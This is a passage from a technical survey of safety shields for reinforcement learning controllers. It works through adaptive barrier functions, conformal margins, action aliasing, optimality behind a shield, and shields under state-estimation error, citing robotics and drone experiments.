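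On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed variables, the shield overrode the learner at every step, and the robot earned exactly the 1,000 points available for staying upright. The known invariant set surrounds a standing position, and more data about the dynamics cannot make up for a fallback controller that can only stand still. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that complex robots need larger verified sets or better fallback controllers.

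### Shields that loosen as evidence arrives

A Gaussian process also depends on its *kernel*, a formula that expresses how smooth the unknown function is expected to be. Feng, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) that such assumptions are nearly impossible to validate by experiment. In their method, an expert writes bounds on the unknown quantities into the safety proof before the system runs, and the shield tightens the bounds as measurements arrive.

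One of their examples is a train that must stop before a fixed point. A commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. If B is the hardest braking the controller can command, θ is at least θ_low and φ is at most φ_high, then the train can brake at θ_low·B − φ_high or better. The invariant set is

d ≥ v²/(2(θ_low·B − φ_high))

With B = 5 m/s², θ_low = 0.6 and φ_high = 0, the guaranteed braking is 3 m/s², and the train needs 66.7 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements raise θ_low to 0.9, it needs 44.4 metres. The method requires a proof that tighter bounds never shrink the safe set, so that a safe state remains safe as the bounds tighten.

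Measurements are noisy, so every new bound has some chance of being wrong. Suppose each measurement of acceleration has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and the designer accepts a one-in-a-million chance of error. A bound from one measurement then needs a margin of 2.4 m/s², while a bound from the average of 25 measurements needs only about 0.5 m/s². The shield starts with a *safety budget* ε and subtracts the accepted chance of error each time it computes a new bound. When the budget runs out, it keeps the last bounds. The whole run is therefore safe with probability at least 1 − ε, however long it lasts.

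The learner may choose when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must do so without access to the measured values. Otherwise it could discard all but the most favourable measurement. For a similar reason, it must not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

The train's guarantee assumes that θ and φ stay constant during the run. If rain starts after the shield has established that θ is at least 0.9, the bound becomes false but the shield keeps using it. Feng and colleagues also show how to handle a quantity that changes at a limited rate. In a second version, the track has an unknown slope whose pull on the train can be at most 2 m/s². If the pull varies by at most 0.01 m/s² per metre and the track is level at the train's current position, the pull stays below 0.67 m/s² for the next 66.7 metres. The train can therefore count on braking at 4.33 m/s² and needs only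 46.2 metres to stop. As the train moves on, the bound from the old measurement loosens at the same rate, and the invariant set already accounts for this.

In this second version, with accurate sensors, the adaptive shield averaged a return of 9.1 in simulation, compared with 5.8 when it did not learn the bounds. An unshielded learner averaged 10.0 but crashed about 100 times during training. The shielded learners never crashed in any of the paper's five settings, though the simulations satisfied the proofs' assumptions. The proofs take expert work, but 27 of the 32 statements needed almost no human guidance, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

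### Putting the estimate inside the certificate

An *adaptive barrier function* includes the estimation error in the certificate. Suppose an unknown constant θ, such as the pull of a steady slope, affects the motion:

ẋ = f(x, u) + p(x)θ

Let θ̂ be the controller's current estimate and e = θ − θ̂ its error. Now consider

H = h(x) − e²/(2Γ)

where the constant Γ > 0 sets how quickly the estimate changes. The controller cannot calculate H, because it does not know e, but it can still keep H from falling. If it changes θ̂ at the rate −Γ∇h(x)·p(x), all the terms that contain the unknown error cancel, which leaves

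Ḣ = ∇h(x) · (f(x, u) + p(x)θ̂)

The controller has access to every term on the right-hand side. A shield that keeps this expression non-negative also keeps H from falling. If H is non-negative at the start, h never drops below e²/(2Γ), so the system stays safe at every moment, even if the estimate never becomes accurate.

The system must start with enough margin to cover the initial error. With Γ = 1 and an error of up to 2, h must start at 2 or more. The proof also requires that θ stay constant and that some action always satisfy the condition. If θ jumps by 2 when the estimate is correct, H drops by 2, and the guarantee is lost unless h was at least 2.

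Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024) point out in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* that adaptive methods of this kind assume full knowledge of how the control input affects the system. This assumption can hold for a car on an unknown slope, but not for a car whose braking strength is unknown.

### A learned certificate that made a robot arm unstable

Cirrincione and Fagiolini combine online estimation with a learned Lyapunov function V for robot arms. Their starting point is a classical adaptive controller by Slotine and Li, which estimates physical parameters such as masses while the arm moves. A reinforcement learner adds a limited torque on top. The shield requires V to shrink at a rate of at least αV. This requirement is linear in the torque τ and has the form r·τ ≤ c, where r and c depend on the state. The shield can therefore calculate the nearest permitted torque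 directly:

τ_exec = τ_prop − (max(0, r·τ_prop − c)/‖r‖²) r

In the main experiment, a simulated two-joint arm followed a moving target while carrying different payloads. The table gives its root-mean-square tracking error under normal friction.

| Payload | Classical controller | With learner and shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0.50 rad | 22.10 rad |
| 0.2 kg | 0.42 rad | 3.60 rad |
| 0.4 kg | 0.42 rad | 0.19 rad |
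| 0.6 kg | 0.46 rad | 0.49 rad |
| 1.5 kg | 0.69 rad | 0.88 rad |

The shielded learner did much better with a 0.4 kg payload, where its training had been most effective. With no payload, its error amounted to more than three full turns of a joint.

Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace this failure mainly to the formula for the correction. Where r is almost zero, the torque hardly affects V, so the shield needs a very large torque to change V. If a proposal exceeds the limit by 0.01 and r has length 0.001, the correction is 10 newton metres, as large as the learner's entire allowance. Even rounding errors can then produce violent movements. Turning the shield off where r is very small reduced the instability but did not remove it, so Cirrincione and Fagiolini suspect that the learned policy also contributed.

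In theory, V shrinks exponentially at all times as long as the model is exact or its error stays below the assumed bound. But with the paper's constants, the theorem allows the state to grow to about 316 times its initial size before it has to shrink. The error bound is also an estimate, because training measures the model's average error, while the theorem depends on the largest error. In a separate comparison at 0.4 kg, the shield without an error margin reduced the tracking error by 41 per cent relative to the classical controller. With a margin, the tracking error was 6 per cent larger than the classical controller's.

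In experiments with a seven-joint arm, the shield kept intervening about 70 per cent of the time when training resumed with an existing certificate and a new reward, compared with 36 per cent when training started from scratch. The certificate had adapted to the old policy and penalised departures from it. A learned certificate can therefore suit one controller much better than another, even if its proof does not depend on the controller. Cirrincione and Fagiolini recommend training a new certificate whenever the task or the reward changes.

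### Calibrating a margin from recorded errors

*Conformal calibration* derives a margin from past prediction errors without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, from September 2026, applies this method to simulated adaptive cruise control. The paper records 500 transitions, measures how far each predicted state was from the actual one, and sorts the errors. The 451st smallest was 0.092. If the next transition comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its error is at most 0.092 with probability at least 90 per cent.

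To turn this into a safety condition, the filter must allow for the effect of an error in the state on the safety margin, which can be up to 1.80 times the size of the error. An action with a predicted margin of at least 0.17 therefore keeps the next state safe with probability at least 90 per cent. But the tested filters started from a default margin of 0.092, which is too small for this argument to apply.

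The 90 per cent figure applies to a single step and is an average over possible calibration data and situations. Errors could be much more common in the rare situations where the car is close to the vehicle ahead. Adding up a 10 per cent risk per step leaves no guarantee after ten steps, and a full run has 500. The adaptive version recalculates its margin from recent errors during the run, but the paper gives no formal guarantee for these updates.

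The next table compares five filters on 2,400 simulated runs each. A run counts as safe if the car always keeps a gap of at least 3 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.5 seconds. The last column is in units of the normalised action, which ranges from −1 to 1.

| Filter | Safe runs | Average correction |
|---|---|---|
| One nominal model | 1,785 | 0.0177 |
| Eight models, fixed margin of 0.092 | 2,133 | 0.0172 |
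| Adaptive models and margin | 2,262 | 0.0183 |
| Fixed margin of 0.45 | 2,287 | 0.0188 |
| Barrier condition for all eight models | 2,375 | 0.0179 |

The worst-case filter in the last row was the safest, and its corrections were no larger on average than the adaptive filter's. However, it had an advantage because all four test conditions used combinations of vehicle mass, road slope and actuator strength that were among its eight models. In a separate timing test, the adaptive filter needed 21 per cent less computing time but was safe in 161 of 180 runs, against 170 for the worst-case filter. In another test, a well-chosen fixed margin did about as well as the adaptive one, with 162 safe runs out of 180 against 158. These results support having a margin but give little reason to adjust it during the run.

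One of the paper's comparison methods, adaptive conformal inference, illustrates a guarantee that holds on average over time. It changes the tolerated error rate α after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + 0.01(0.1 − Iₜ)

where Iₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers α by 0.009 and so widens the margin, while every other step raises α by 0.001. These changes balance only if one step in ten is a miss. As long as α stays bounded, the long-run share of misses therefore approaches 10 per cent, even if the system keeps changing. The tested version does not let α fall below 0.01, however, so misses could continue indefinitely once it reaches that limit. And even a correct average would allow all the misses to occur when the car is closest to the vehicle ahead.

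### Checking whether the model still fits

A shield can also test its model by comparing predictions with what happens. On a dry road, full braking for a tenth of a second should reduce the car's speed by 0.5 m/s. If the speed falls by only 0.3 m/s and the speedometer is accurate to 0.05 m/s, the dry-road model is wrong.

The timing of such a test matters as much as its accuracy. Coasting provides no information about the car's brakes. If the car first brakes hard at 40 metres, the test will reveal the wet road too late to prevent a crash. The car has to test its brakes while it still has at least 66.7 metres left, so it must stay in the worst-case set until the test has succeeded.

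With several candidate models, the shield can start by protecting against all of them and then discard those that observations contradict. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind. The guarantee holds at every step if the true model is among the candidates and noise never eliminates it. The cruise-control filter uses a rougher rule. It keeps up to four models whose recent errors are close to the smallest, and brings back all eight for a while if the errors become unusually large. In a test with 180 runs, this selection did not change the number of safe runs, which was 144 with a fixed margin and 161 with an adjustable one.

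*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel et al., 2026) deals with changes that engineers already know about. A company may have one model of a vehicle's brakes, another of its mass and a third inside the shield. If someone fits weaker brakes and updates only the brake model, the shield becomes outdated. The paper's method links the models, checks that they agree, and updates the shield automatically when another model changes. It does not compare predictions with the vehicle's actual motion, so it cannot detect brake wear that nobody has measured.

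Stolz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that drives to a goal past ten round obstacles. The shield keeps the distance to each obstacle above mv²/(2F), where m is the robot's mass and F its braking force, which is the braking car's formula with b = F/m. They trained the controller with a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2, then varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and the force from 0.5 to 3.5. With the old shield, the robot hit obstacles, mainly when its brakes were weak or its mass was high. Updating the shield prevented collisions at every setting tested, without retraining the controller. Retraining the controller as well made little difference in many cases.

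The updated shield's guarantee again holds at every step if the new values are correct. It does not cover the time between a physical change and the update. The experiment did not test that period, because the robot's mass and brakes stayed the same within each run.

### Exploring safely to enlarge the set

A shield that learns needs data to show that more states are safe, but collecting the data may require visiting those states first. For example, a car that must stay in the wet-road set cannot test whether it could brake later.

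The system can often collect the evidence without leaving the trusted set. The car can brake hard at 100 metres, measure a deceleration of 5 m/s², and conclude that 40 metres would be enough from 20 m/s. This works because the same deceleration b applies at both distances. A Gaussian process relies on smoothness instead, so an observation is most informative about nearby states, and the trusted region grows outwards step by step. Goodall and Belardinelli also train their learner on short runs simulated with the Gaussian process, where it can try dangerous actions without consequences.

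A learner can also look for information deliberately. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, a robot must cross a river at night by a bridge whose position it does not know. The shield blocks the crossing until the robot has located the bridge. The robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. Its average return was 4.2, compared with −5.0 when the shield could not use new observations. An unshielded learner crashed about 326 times on average during training.

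Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework to Increase Safety of Learning Algorithms for Dynamical Systems*, accept some failures. They consider an exact safe region too hard to compute for complex machines such as quadcopters, so they estimate one from a simplified model. When the learner reaches the edge of this region, a corrective controller takes over, and the shield records whether it brings the machine back. The shield expands the region after successes and learns from failures to avoid similar situations. This method gives no absolute guarantee of safety, which may be reasonable for a cheap drone in a padded room but not for one that carries passengers.

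Suppose a system moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f is completely unknown. Ray and colleagues prove that a controller needs more data than the present state to guarantee that the system never leaves the safe set. Whatever action the controller chooses at the edge of the safe set based on the present state alone, some f would push the system out.

However, a very short history can be enough. The controller can work out what f was an instant ago from the velocity and the action in effect at that moment. Because f is continuous, it has hardly changed since. Ray and colleagues use this to construct a policy that keeps the system safe with an arbitrarily short history, even if g is only partly known. The controller must know the exact directions in which its inputs push the system and roughly how strongly they push, and it needs at least as many independent inputs as there are state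 variables. The braking car does not meet this last condition because it has two state variables, distance and speed, but only one input, which cannot change the distance immediately.

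## Does overriding a learner harm what it learns?

When a shield overrides a reinforcement learner, the learner does not observe what its own action would have done, and the reward it receives results from the shield's action instead. A learner that has always acted behind a shield may also behave badly without one. But a shield that prevents crashes lets the learner spend more of its training on runs that can succeed. Könighofer and colleagues write that shields often speed up learning, but that experience of unsafe states can help a learner generalise.

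### Which action earned the reward?

Suppose the car is 52 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 m/s, with a decision every half second. Its shield allows accelerations up to about 0.9 m/s². If the learner proposes 1.5 m/s², a projecting shield executes 0.9 m/s² instead, and the learner then receives a reward.

Many learning algorithms for continuous actions combine an *actor*, which proposes actions, with a *critic*, which estimates the total reward that will follow an action in a given state. The actor shifts its proposals in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. If a shield replaces a proposed action of 1.5 with 0.9, the designer must decide which of the two actions to pair with the reward when training the critic.

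Published advice conflicts on which action a learner should be trained on after an override. Könighofer and colleagues recommend the executed action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does too, because the critic would otherwise assign outcomes to actions that were never taken. But Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, assign the outcome to the action the learner proposed.

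*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward can be credited to either the proposed action or the executed one. If the designer treats the shield as part of the environment, the reward belongs to the proposed action, because proposing it in that environment leads to that reward. If the shield is treated as the last step of the policy, the reward belongs to the executed action. The paper proves that the best achievable value is the same in both cases. For some algorithms with randomised policies and a critic that rates states rather than actions, even the individual training updates are identical.

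Mixing the two conventions makes the critic's estimates unreliable. A critic trained only on executed actions has no data on accelerations above 0.9 in this state, so its estimate for an actor's proposal of 1.5 is a guess. Crediting executed actions also requires running the shield on the next action in every training update, which made Kushwaha and Biron's training about six times slower.

### When many proposals become one action

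In the same state, the shield changes proposals of 1, 1.5 and 2 m/s² all to 0.9. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. Suppose the best acceleration is 0.5. An accurate critic that evaluates the proposed rather than the executed action gives all three proposals the same value, so a learner proposing 1.5 gets no signal that a lower acceleration would be better.

The problem remains when the shield is treated as part of the policy. The critic can then rate 0.5 above 0.9, but a small change to the proposal of 1.5 leaves the executed action at 0.9, so the actor still gets no gradient. In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, aliasing did more damage in this arrangement than when the shield was part of the environment. An imperfect critic may help in the latter case, because its errors can give the actor a nonzero gradient.

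Kushwaha and Biron found that aliasing can stop learning altogether. When they trained a simulated cart to balance a pole, 4 of 10 runs never learned the task. Those runs ended with returns between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others. In a failed run, the filter mapped 55 per cent of the action range to a single action, and the critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in one that learned the task.

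A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each correction:

w‖u_prop − u_exec‖²

With w = 1, the penalty for the car's learner is 0.36 points for a proposal of 1.5 and 1.21 for a proposal of 2. This pushes the learner to lower its proposals to 0.9, and below that it can tell actions apart again. With a weight of 0.3, all ten of Kushwaha and Biron's runs learned the task. When they kept the penalty but trained the critic on executed actions, one run in ten still stalled. That difference is too small to show which convention is better. The weight also matters, since one run recovered only partially with a weight of 1.

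The penalty changes the learner's objective. A deterministic learner can avoid it by proposing the corrected action itself, so the penalty does not lower its best achievable reward. But a learner that adds random noise to its actions is penalized whenever the noise pushes an action past the limit, so it has an incentive to stay farther from the limit than necessary.

### Why a perfect shield costs nothing in the end

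Oh and colleagues proved in October 2025 that a learner behind a sufficiently permissive shield can do as well as the best policy that is always safe. Write φ(s, a) for the action that the shield executes when the learner proposes a in state s. The *filtered decision process* has the same actions as the original, but its only states are those in the maximal safe set. Its transition probabilities and rewards are

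P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

The learner needs no information about the shield. If it chooses "accelerate" at the edge of the safe set, the shield makes the car brake, and the learner can treat braking as the effect of that action.

An action is safe if every possible next state lies in the maximal safe set. A perfect shield executes only safe actions and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so learning is safe by the earlier induction.

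Convergence guarantees carry over because the filtered process is an ordinary Markov decision process. Its transition probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and the learner's proposed action, and they do not change over time. An algorithm proven to converge on every such process with bounded rewards therefore converges on this one too, provided the proof's other conditions hold, such as the algorithm continuing to try all the relevant actions.

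To show that the result is also the best safe policy, Oh and colleagues compare two equations. Let V(s) be the highest expected total reward from state s, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. In the filtered process,

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). The shield never executes an unsafe action, and the learner can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Taking the maximum over all proposals is therefore the same as taking it over the safe actions:

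V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

This is the equation for the best policy that never risks failure. Because γ is below 1, it has only one bounded solution, so the two values are equal. If a learner comes within ε of the best return in the filtered process, it also comes within ε of the best safe return, provided the same shield stays on.

The comparison covers only policies that have no chance of failing. A policy that accepts a small risk may get more reward, as the delivery drone in the wind did when its shield tolerated some risk.

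### Testing the assumptions

A perfect shield needs the maximal safe set, which designers can rarely compute for systems with more than about six variables. If the shield uses a smaller invariant set and allows every action that keeps the system inside it, the same proof shows that the learner can find the best policy within that set. How much reward the learner loses depends on which safe states the set leaves out.

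For example, suppose the coarse car from the safety game starts at rest 9 cells from the line and loses one point per step until it stops on the line. A perfect shield lets it travel at speeds 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so it loses 6 points. A cruder shield might keep the car in states with speed 0 or 1, which also form an invariant set. The car then needs nine steps at speed 1 and another to stop, so it loses 10 points. The learner is safe and can converge behind either shield, but no amount of training behind the cruder one will recover the 4-point difference.

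The theorem also requires the shield and the system to stay the same. A shield that loosens as evidence arrives breaks this assumption, because a proposal that used to make the car brake may now let it coast, which makes the critic's old data misleading. *FAITH* (2026) credits proposed actions and adds no safety term to the task reward, but it trains its filter alongside the task policy, so its learner also faces a changing process. If the shield eventually stops changing, the theorem applies from then on. A related problem arises when the shield tracks how much risk the system has already taken, because the same proposal in the same state can then have different effects. The designer can fix this by including that record in the state the learner observes.

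Every training run must also start inside the safe set, as in the original safety proof. Finally, the learning algorithm must already have a convergence guarantee that can carry over. Algorithms with neural networks often have none, so the stalled cart-pole runs do not contradict the theorem. The theorem also does not cover how long learning takes.

### Learning behind a shield in simulation

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments. In the Goal task, a small car has to reach a target inside a walled square without hitting any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it has to drive quickly along a circle without crossing the surrounding walls.

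The study compared two shields, both built from a learned fallback policy. The rollout-based shield, a form of model predictive shielding, simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback and requires the car to nearly stop. The value-based shield uses a neural network's estimate of the safety margin. The baselines were the same learning algorithm without a shield, whose runs ended at the first violation, and a standard method that limits an expected cost.

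Over five random seeds per task, the rollout-based shield had no violations during training. The value-based shield had some because its network made errors, but it had fewer than either unshielded method. In the Goal task, both shielded learners matched the final return of the unshielded algorithm. In the Circle task, the learner with the rollout-based shield learned faster than the others and ended with a higher return. This is likely because the reward for speed drives an unshielded learner into the walls, which ends its runs early.

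The results show no visible loss from shielding, but they do not directly test the theorem's claim of optimality, because neither shield was perfect and the best safe return on these tasks is unknown. The comparison also leaves out the work of building the shields. Oh and colleagues trained the fallback for 2 million simulated steps, while the main comparison allowed 100,000 steps of task training for Goal and 150,000 for Circle. However, the same shield can be reused for other tasks as long as the car and the failure set do not change.

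Könighofer and colleagues report an even clearer benefit in a grid world with two drones. The learner flies one drone and must deliver packages without hitting a building or the other drone. The shield assumes that the second drone tries to collide, so its guarantee holds however that drone behaves. Averaged over five runs, the unshielded learner eventually earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but only after many collisions. The shielded learner never collided and converged much faster.

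The hard part of this task is avoiding the second drone, and the shield handles that. Because it is a pre-shield, the executed action is always the one the learner chose, so there is no ambiguity about which action to credit. The Q-learner on the GPU platform likewise earned more reward with its shield than without it. In all these tasks, failures end runs early or bring large penalties, which favours a shield.

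### Taking the shield away

The optimality theorem covers only a learner that keeps its shield. At the edge of the safe set, proposing "accelerate" earns the same reward as proposing "brake", because the shield makes the car brake either way. An optimal learner may therefore propose either, and if the designer removes the shield, the car may accelerate into the wall.

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles while a central filter corrected their actions. When they removed the filter, the robots trained with a standard actor-critic method collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes.

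There are still good reasons to remove a shield. It may be more conservative than the task requires, or too slow. A central filter for a team of robots needs every robot's state and proposed action, and the number of constraints grows with the square of the number of robots. With 20 robots, the filter took 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, compared sudden and gradual removal of a shield. They trained learners that see only part of the state in six grid worlds. After 1,000 episodes, they either switched the shield off or began applying it with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of violations across the six worlds for 5,000 training episodes.

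| Use of the shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

Removing the shield gradually lets the learner occasionally experience the result of a forbidden action while the shield still blocks most of them. The learner comes to avoid such actions, but a few real failures occur in the process. Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield in settings where entering a bad state is unfortunate but not critical to safety.

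Penalising a learner for the filter's corrections also makes it less dependent on the filter. Kushwaha and Biron trained simulated quadrotors with this penalty, then switched the filter off. The average share of unsafe episodes was at most 2.1 per cent on any task, and the worst single policy was unsafe in 4 per cent of episodes.

Gadipudi and colleagues wanted to avoid collisions during training as well as afterwards. Their learner uses only executed actions and never evaluates the critic on actions missing from the data. But because the filter keeps the robots out of near-collisions, the learner gets no practice at escaping from them. The researchers therefore generate artificial states in which robots are close to each other or to an obstacle, compute the filter's action in each, and train the policy to imitate it, without any robot having to visit those states.

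The imitation contributed most to preventing collisions. With three robots and four obstacles, learning from executed actions without it still led to collisions in 8 per cent of episodes. Adding it cut that rate to zero, and cut even the standard actor-critic learner's rate from 98.3 per cent to zero.

Policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated test episodes run without a filter. With 300 episodes in each of six settings, a true collision rate of up to about 1 per cent in any one setting would still be plausible. Policies that saw the whole scene collided in up to 8.3 per cent of episodes, mainly because they cut through narrow gaps between obstacles instead of waiting as the others did. Policies trained with three robots had no collisions in teams of up to eight, and collided in 3.3 per cent of episodes with twenty robots in random layouts. In 17 of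 18 flights with real quadrotors, with up to five in the air at once, every drone reached its goal without contact.

For robots that control their velocity directly, Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces part of the lost guarantee. If the filter enforced ḣ ≥ −αh and the policy now violates this inequality by at most ν, then h never falls below −ν/α. With α = 1 per second and ν = 0.05 metres per second, a robot can intrude at most 5 centimetres into its safety margin, however long it runs.

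The training error bounds the average violation only on the artificial states. Turning this bound into a collision probability requires assuming that the robots do not visit any kind of situation much more often than training sampled it. For robots with momentum, such as the quadrotors, the error from discrete time steps can take up most of the safety margin, so the case for their safety depends on the tests. The bound also applies to only one trained network, unlike the shield's proof.

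### Softening the override

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, from June 2026, keeps the fallback but brings it in gradually. Its method, AutoSafe, executes a weighted average of the two actions:

u_exec = (1 − λ)u_prop + λu_safe

The weight λ depends on the safety margin m, which runs from 1 deep inside the safe set to 0 at its edge:

λ = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1)/(exp(p) − 1)

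The learner adjusts the positive number p during training. Halfway to the edge, at m = 0.5, the fallback's weight λ is 38 per cent if p = 1 but only 8 per cent if p = 5. At the edge, λ is 1 and the fallback takes over completely. As long as λ is below 1, different proposals lead to different executed actions, so the learner can learn which direction is better. Averaging with the fallback also shrinks the learner's random exploration as the system approaches the edge.

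One experiment tested this on a cart-pole whose fallback always steers the cart to position 0. When the learner's target was also 0, an ordinary switch to the fallback caused few problems. With targets 0.1 and 0.2 metres away, the learner kept triggering the switch, the number of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and the critic's errors grew. With the blend, the learner relied less and less on the fallback for all three targets. The optimality theorem does not cover the ordinary switch, because the switch responds only to the state and so overrides safe proposals as well as unsafe ones.

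The next table shows the average return and number of violations on four simulated tasks, with five seeds each.

| Task | No shield | Switch to fallback | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 478.6 / 74.4 | 384.5 / 0 | 477.7 / 0 |
| Blood glucose control | −155.0 / 24.4 | −124.0 / 0 | −131.2 / 0 |
| Quadrotor | 0.6 / 2,437.2 | 17.5 / 50.0 | 740.8 / 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 601.5 / 1,895.6 | 1,880.5 / 0.2 | 2,015.2 / 0 |

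AutoSafe's gain over the switch was by far the largest on the quadrotor. The switch was slightly better at controlling glucose, and the difference on the four-legged robot was small compared with the variation between seeds. The switch's 50 violations on the quadrotor suggest that its safe set was not invariant there. Some of AutoSafe's advantage on the quadrotor may come from staying away from the edge of the set, where errors in the set matter most.

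In three runs on a physical cart-pole, with 50 decisions per second, the weight on the fallback fell as the learner improved. AutoSafe does not check whether each blended action is safe, so the safety argument still depends on handing over completely to the fallback at the edge.

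## What does the guarantee become when the state is estimated or learned?

The braking car's shield uses the car's speed and its distance from the line, but a real shield has only estimates of these from satellite signals, radar or camera images. The invariant set's guarantee applies to the true state, which can differ from the estimate. At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the shield estimates that the car is 42 metres from the line when it is really 38 metres away, it calculates a margin of 2 metres, but the car will reach the line at about 4.5 m/s even if it brakes at once.

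### An error with a known limit

If the error has a known limit, the shield can plan for the worst state that fits the estimate. Suppose the estimated distance d̂ is wrong by at most 2 metres and the estimated speed v̂ by at most 1 m/s. The car is certainly in the safe set if

d̂ − 2 ≥ (v̂ + 1)²/(2b)

With b = 5 m/s² and an estimated speed of 20 m/s, the estimated distance must be at least 46.1 metres instead of 40. The guarantee still holds at every step, but the usable set is smaller.

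Uncertainty about the state also restricts the choice of action, because a single action has to work for every state that fits the estimate. Full braking works for all of the car's safe states, so the car needs only the larger margin. A larger margin may not be enough for a cyclist heading for a post. If the post is slightly to one side, the cyclist can avoid it by swerving to the other. But a cyclist who cannot tell which side the post is on has no swerve that is certain to work, even though each possible state would be safe if the cyclist knew it.

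Barrier functions can include such a margin too. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) cites earlier "measurement-robust" versions that guarantee safety as long as the perception error stays within a known bound.

Many errors have no such bound. If the distance estimate has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre, it will be too high by more than 3 metres in about one reading out of 740. With ten independent readings a second, that happens every 74 seconds on average. The guarantee is then a probability per step, and the risks add up over a run. Real errors are often not independent. A satellite signal that bounces off a building can shift successive readings in the same direction by tens of metres, so averaging them doesn't help. If a vision system misses the wall altogether, no reasonable margin will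 cover the error.

### Drones with unreliable satellite navigation

In July 2026, Zongo and Wei reported a test in which a shield with a worst-case estimate brought no benefit. They simulated about 65 small delivery drones per run on routes that cross and merge. Once a second, a neural network on each drone chooses whether to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. The network learned with accurate positions, and under those conditions near-collisions, in which two drones come within 100 metres of each other, are rare. In the test, an adversary distorts the positions by up to 60 metres along each axis and the speeds by up to 2 m/s, choosing the errors that best hide danger.

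The *action filter* first computes a worst-case state, in which the drones are closer together and approaching faster than they appear. It then predicts the effect of each of the three actions from that state. Its barrier function combines the distance between two drones with their closing speed, and an action passes if the barrier value falls by no more than 20 per cent over the next second. If the network's action fails the test, the filter executes the nearest action that passes.

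This filter gave no measurable safety gain at any assumed level of degradation. At the most cautious setting, it overrode nearly every action when the real degradation was low, yet near-collisions were no less common. Almost every decision had at least one acceptable action, so a shortage of acceptable actions does not explain this result.

Zongo and Wei attribute this to a mismatch of time horizons. The barrier condition applies one second ahead, while the network has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve an encounter over many seconds. An override interrupts the sequence. The action filter also did worse when the barrier gave more weight to closing speed, which made the filter intervene in encounters that the network would have resolved by itself.

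The filter's model probably contributed as well. The filter had an acceptable action at almost every decision, so a valid invariance proof would have ruled out nearly all near-collisions, and one of the proof's premises must have failed. For example, the prediction assumes that the other drone holds its speed, although that drone runs the same network and may accelerate. The worst-case formula is also flawed, because it moves the drones towards each other by a fixed amount along each axis, even if that carries them past each other. If the filter assumes 70 per cent of the maximum error, it moves each drone 42 metres, so two drones that appear 30 metres apart along one axis swap sides and end up 54 metres apart along it.

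Zongo and Wei also tried an *observation filter*, which gives the network the worst-case state and executes the action the network chooses. The table shows near-collisions per run when the filter's assumed error is 70 per cent of the maximum.

| Actual error, as a share of the maximum | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
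| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

With accurate navigation, the observation filter made near-collisions more frequent. It also has no certificate, since safety depends on how an unverified network responds to pessimistic input. Zongo and Wei therefore think action filters may still be better where regulators demand a formal proof. They did not measure how much the extra caution slows the traffic.

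### Safe sets inside a world model

A robot that acts from camera images has no direct reading of distance or speed. Some failures, such as spilling the contents of a bag, are also hard to describe in those terms. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) therefore computes the safe set inside a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recorded data to predict the results of a robot's actions. An encoder condenses the images into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and another part of the network predicts the next latent state for each action. A classifier assigns each latent state a margin, which is negative for a failure. The safety value function V keeps its earlier form, but the latent state replaces the true state and the learned prediction replaces the equations of motion. Another network learns V from runs simulated in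 the world model, and the filter overrides the robot's controller before the robot reaches a state where V is negative.

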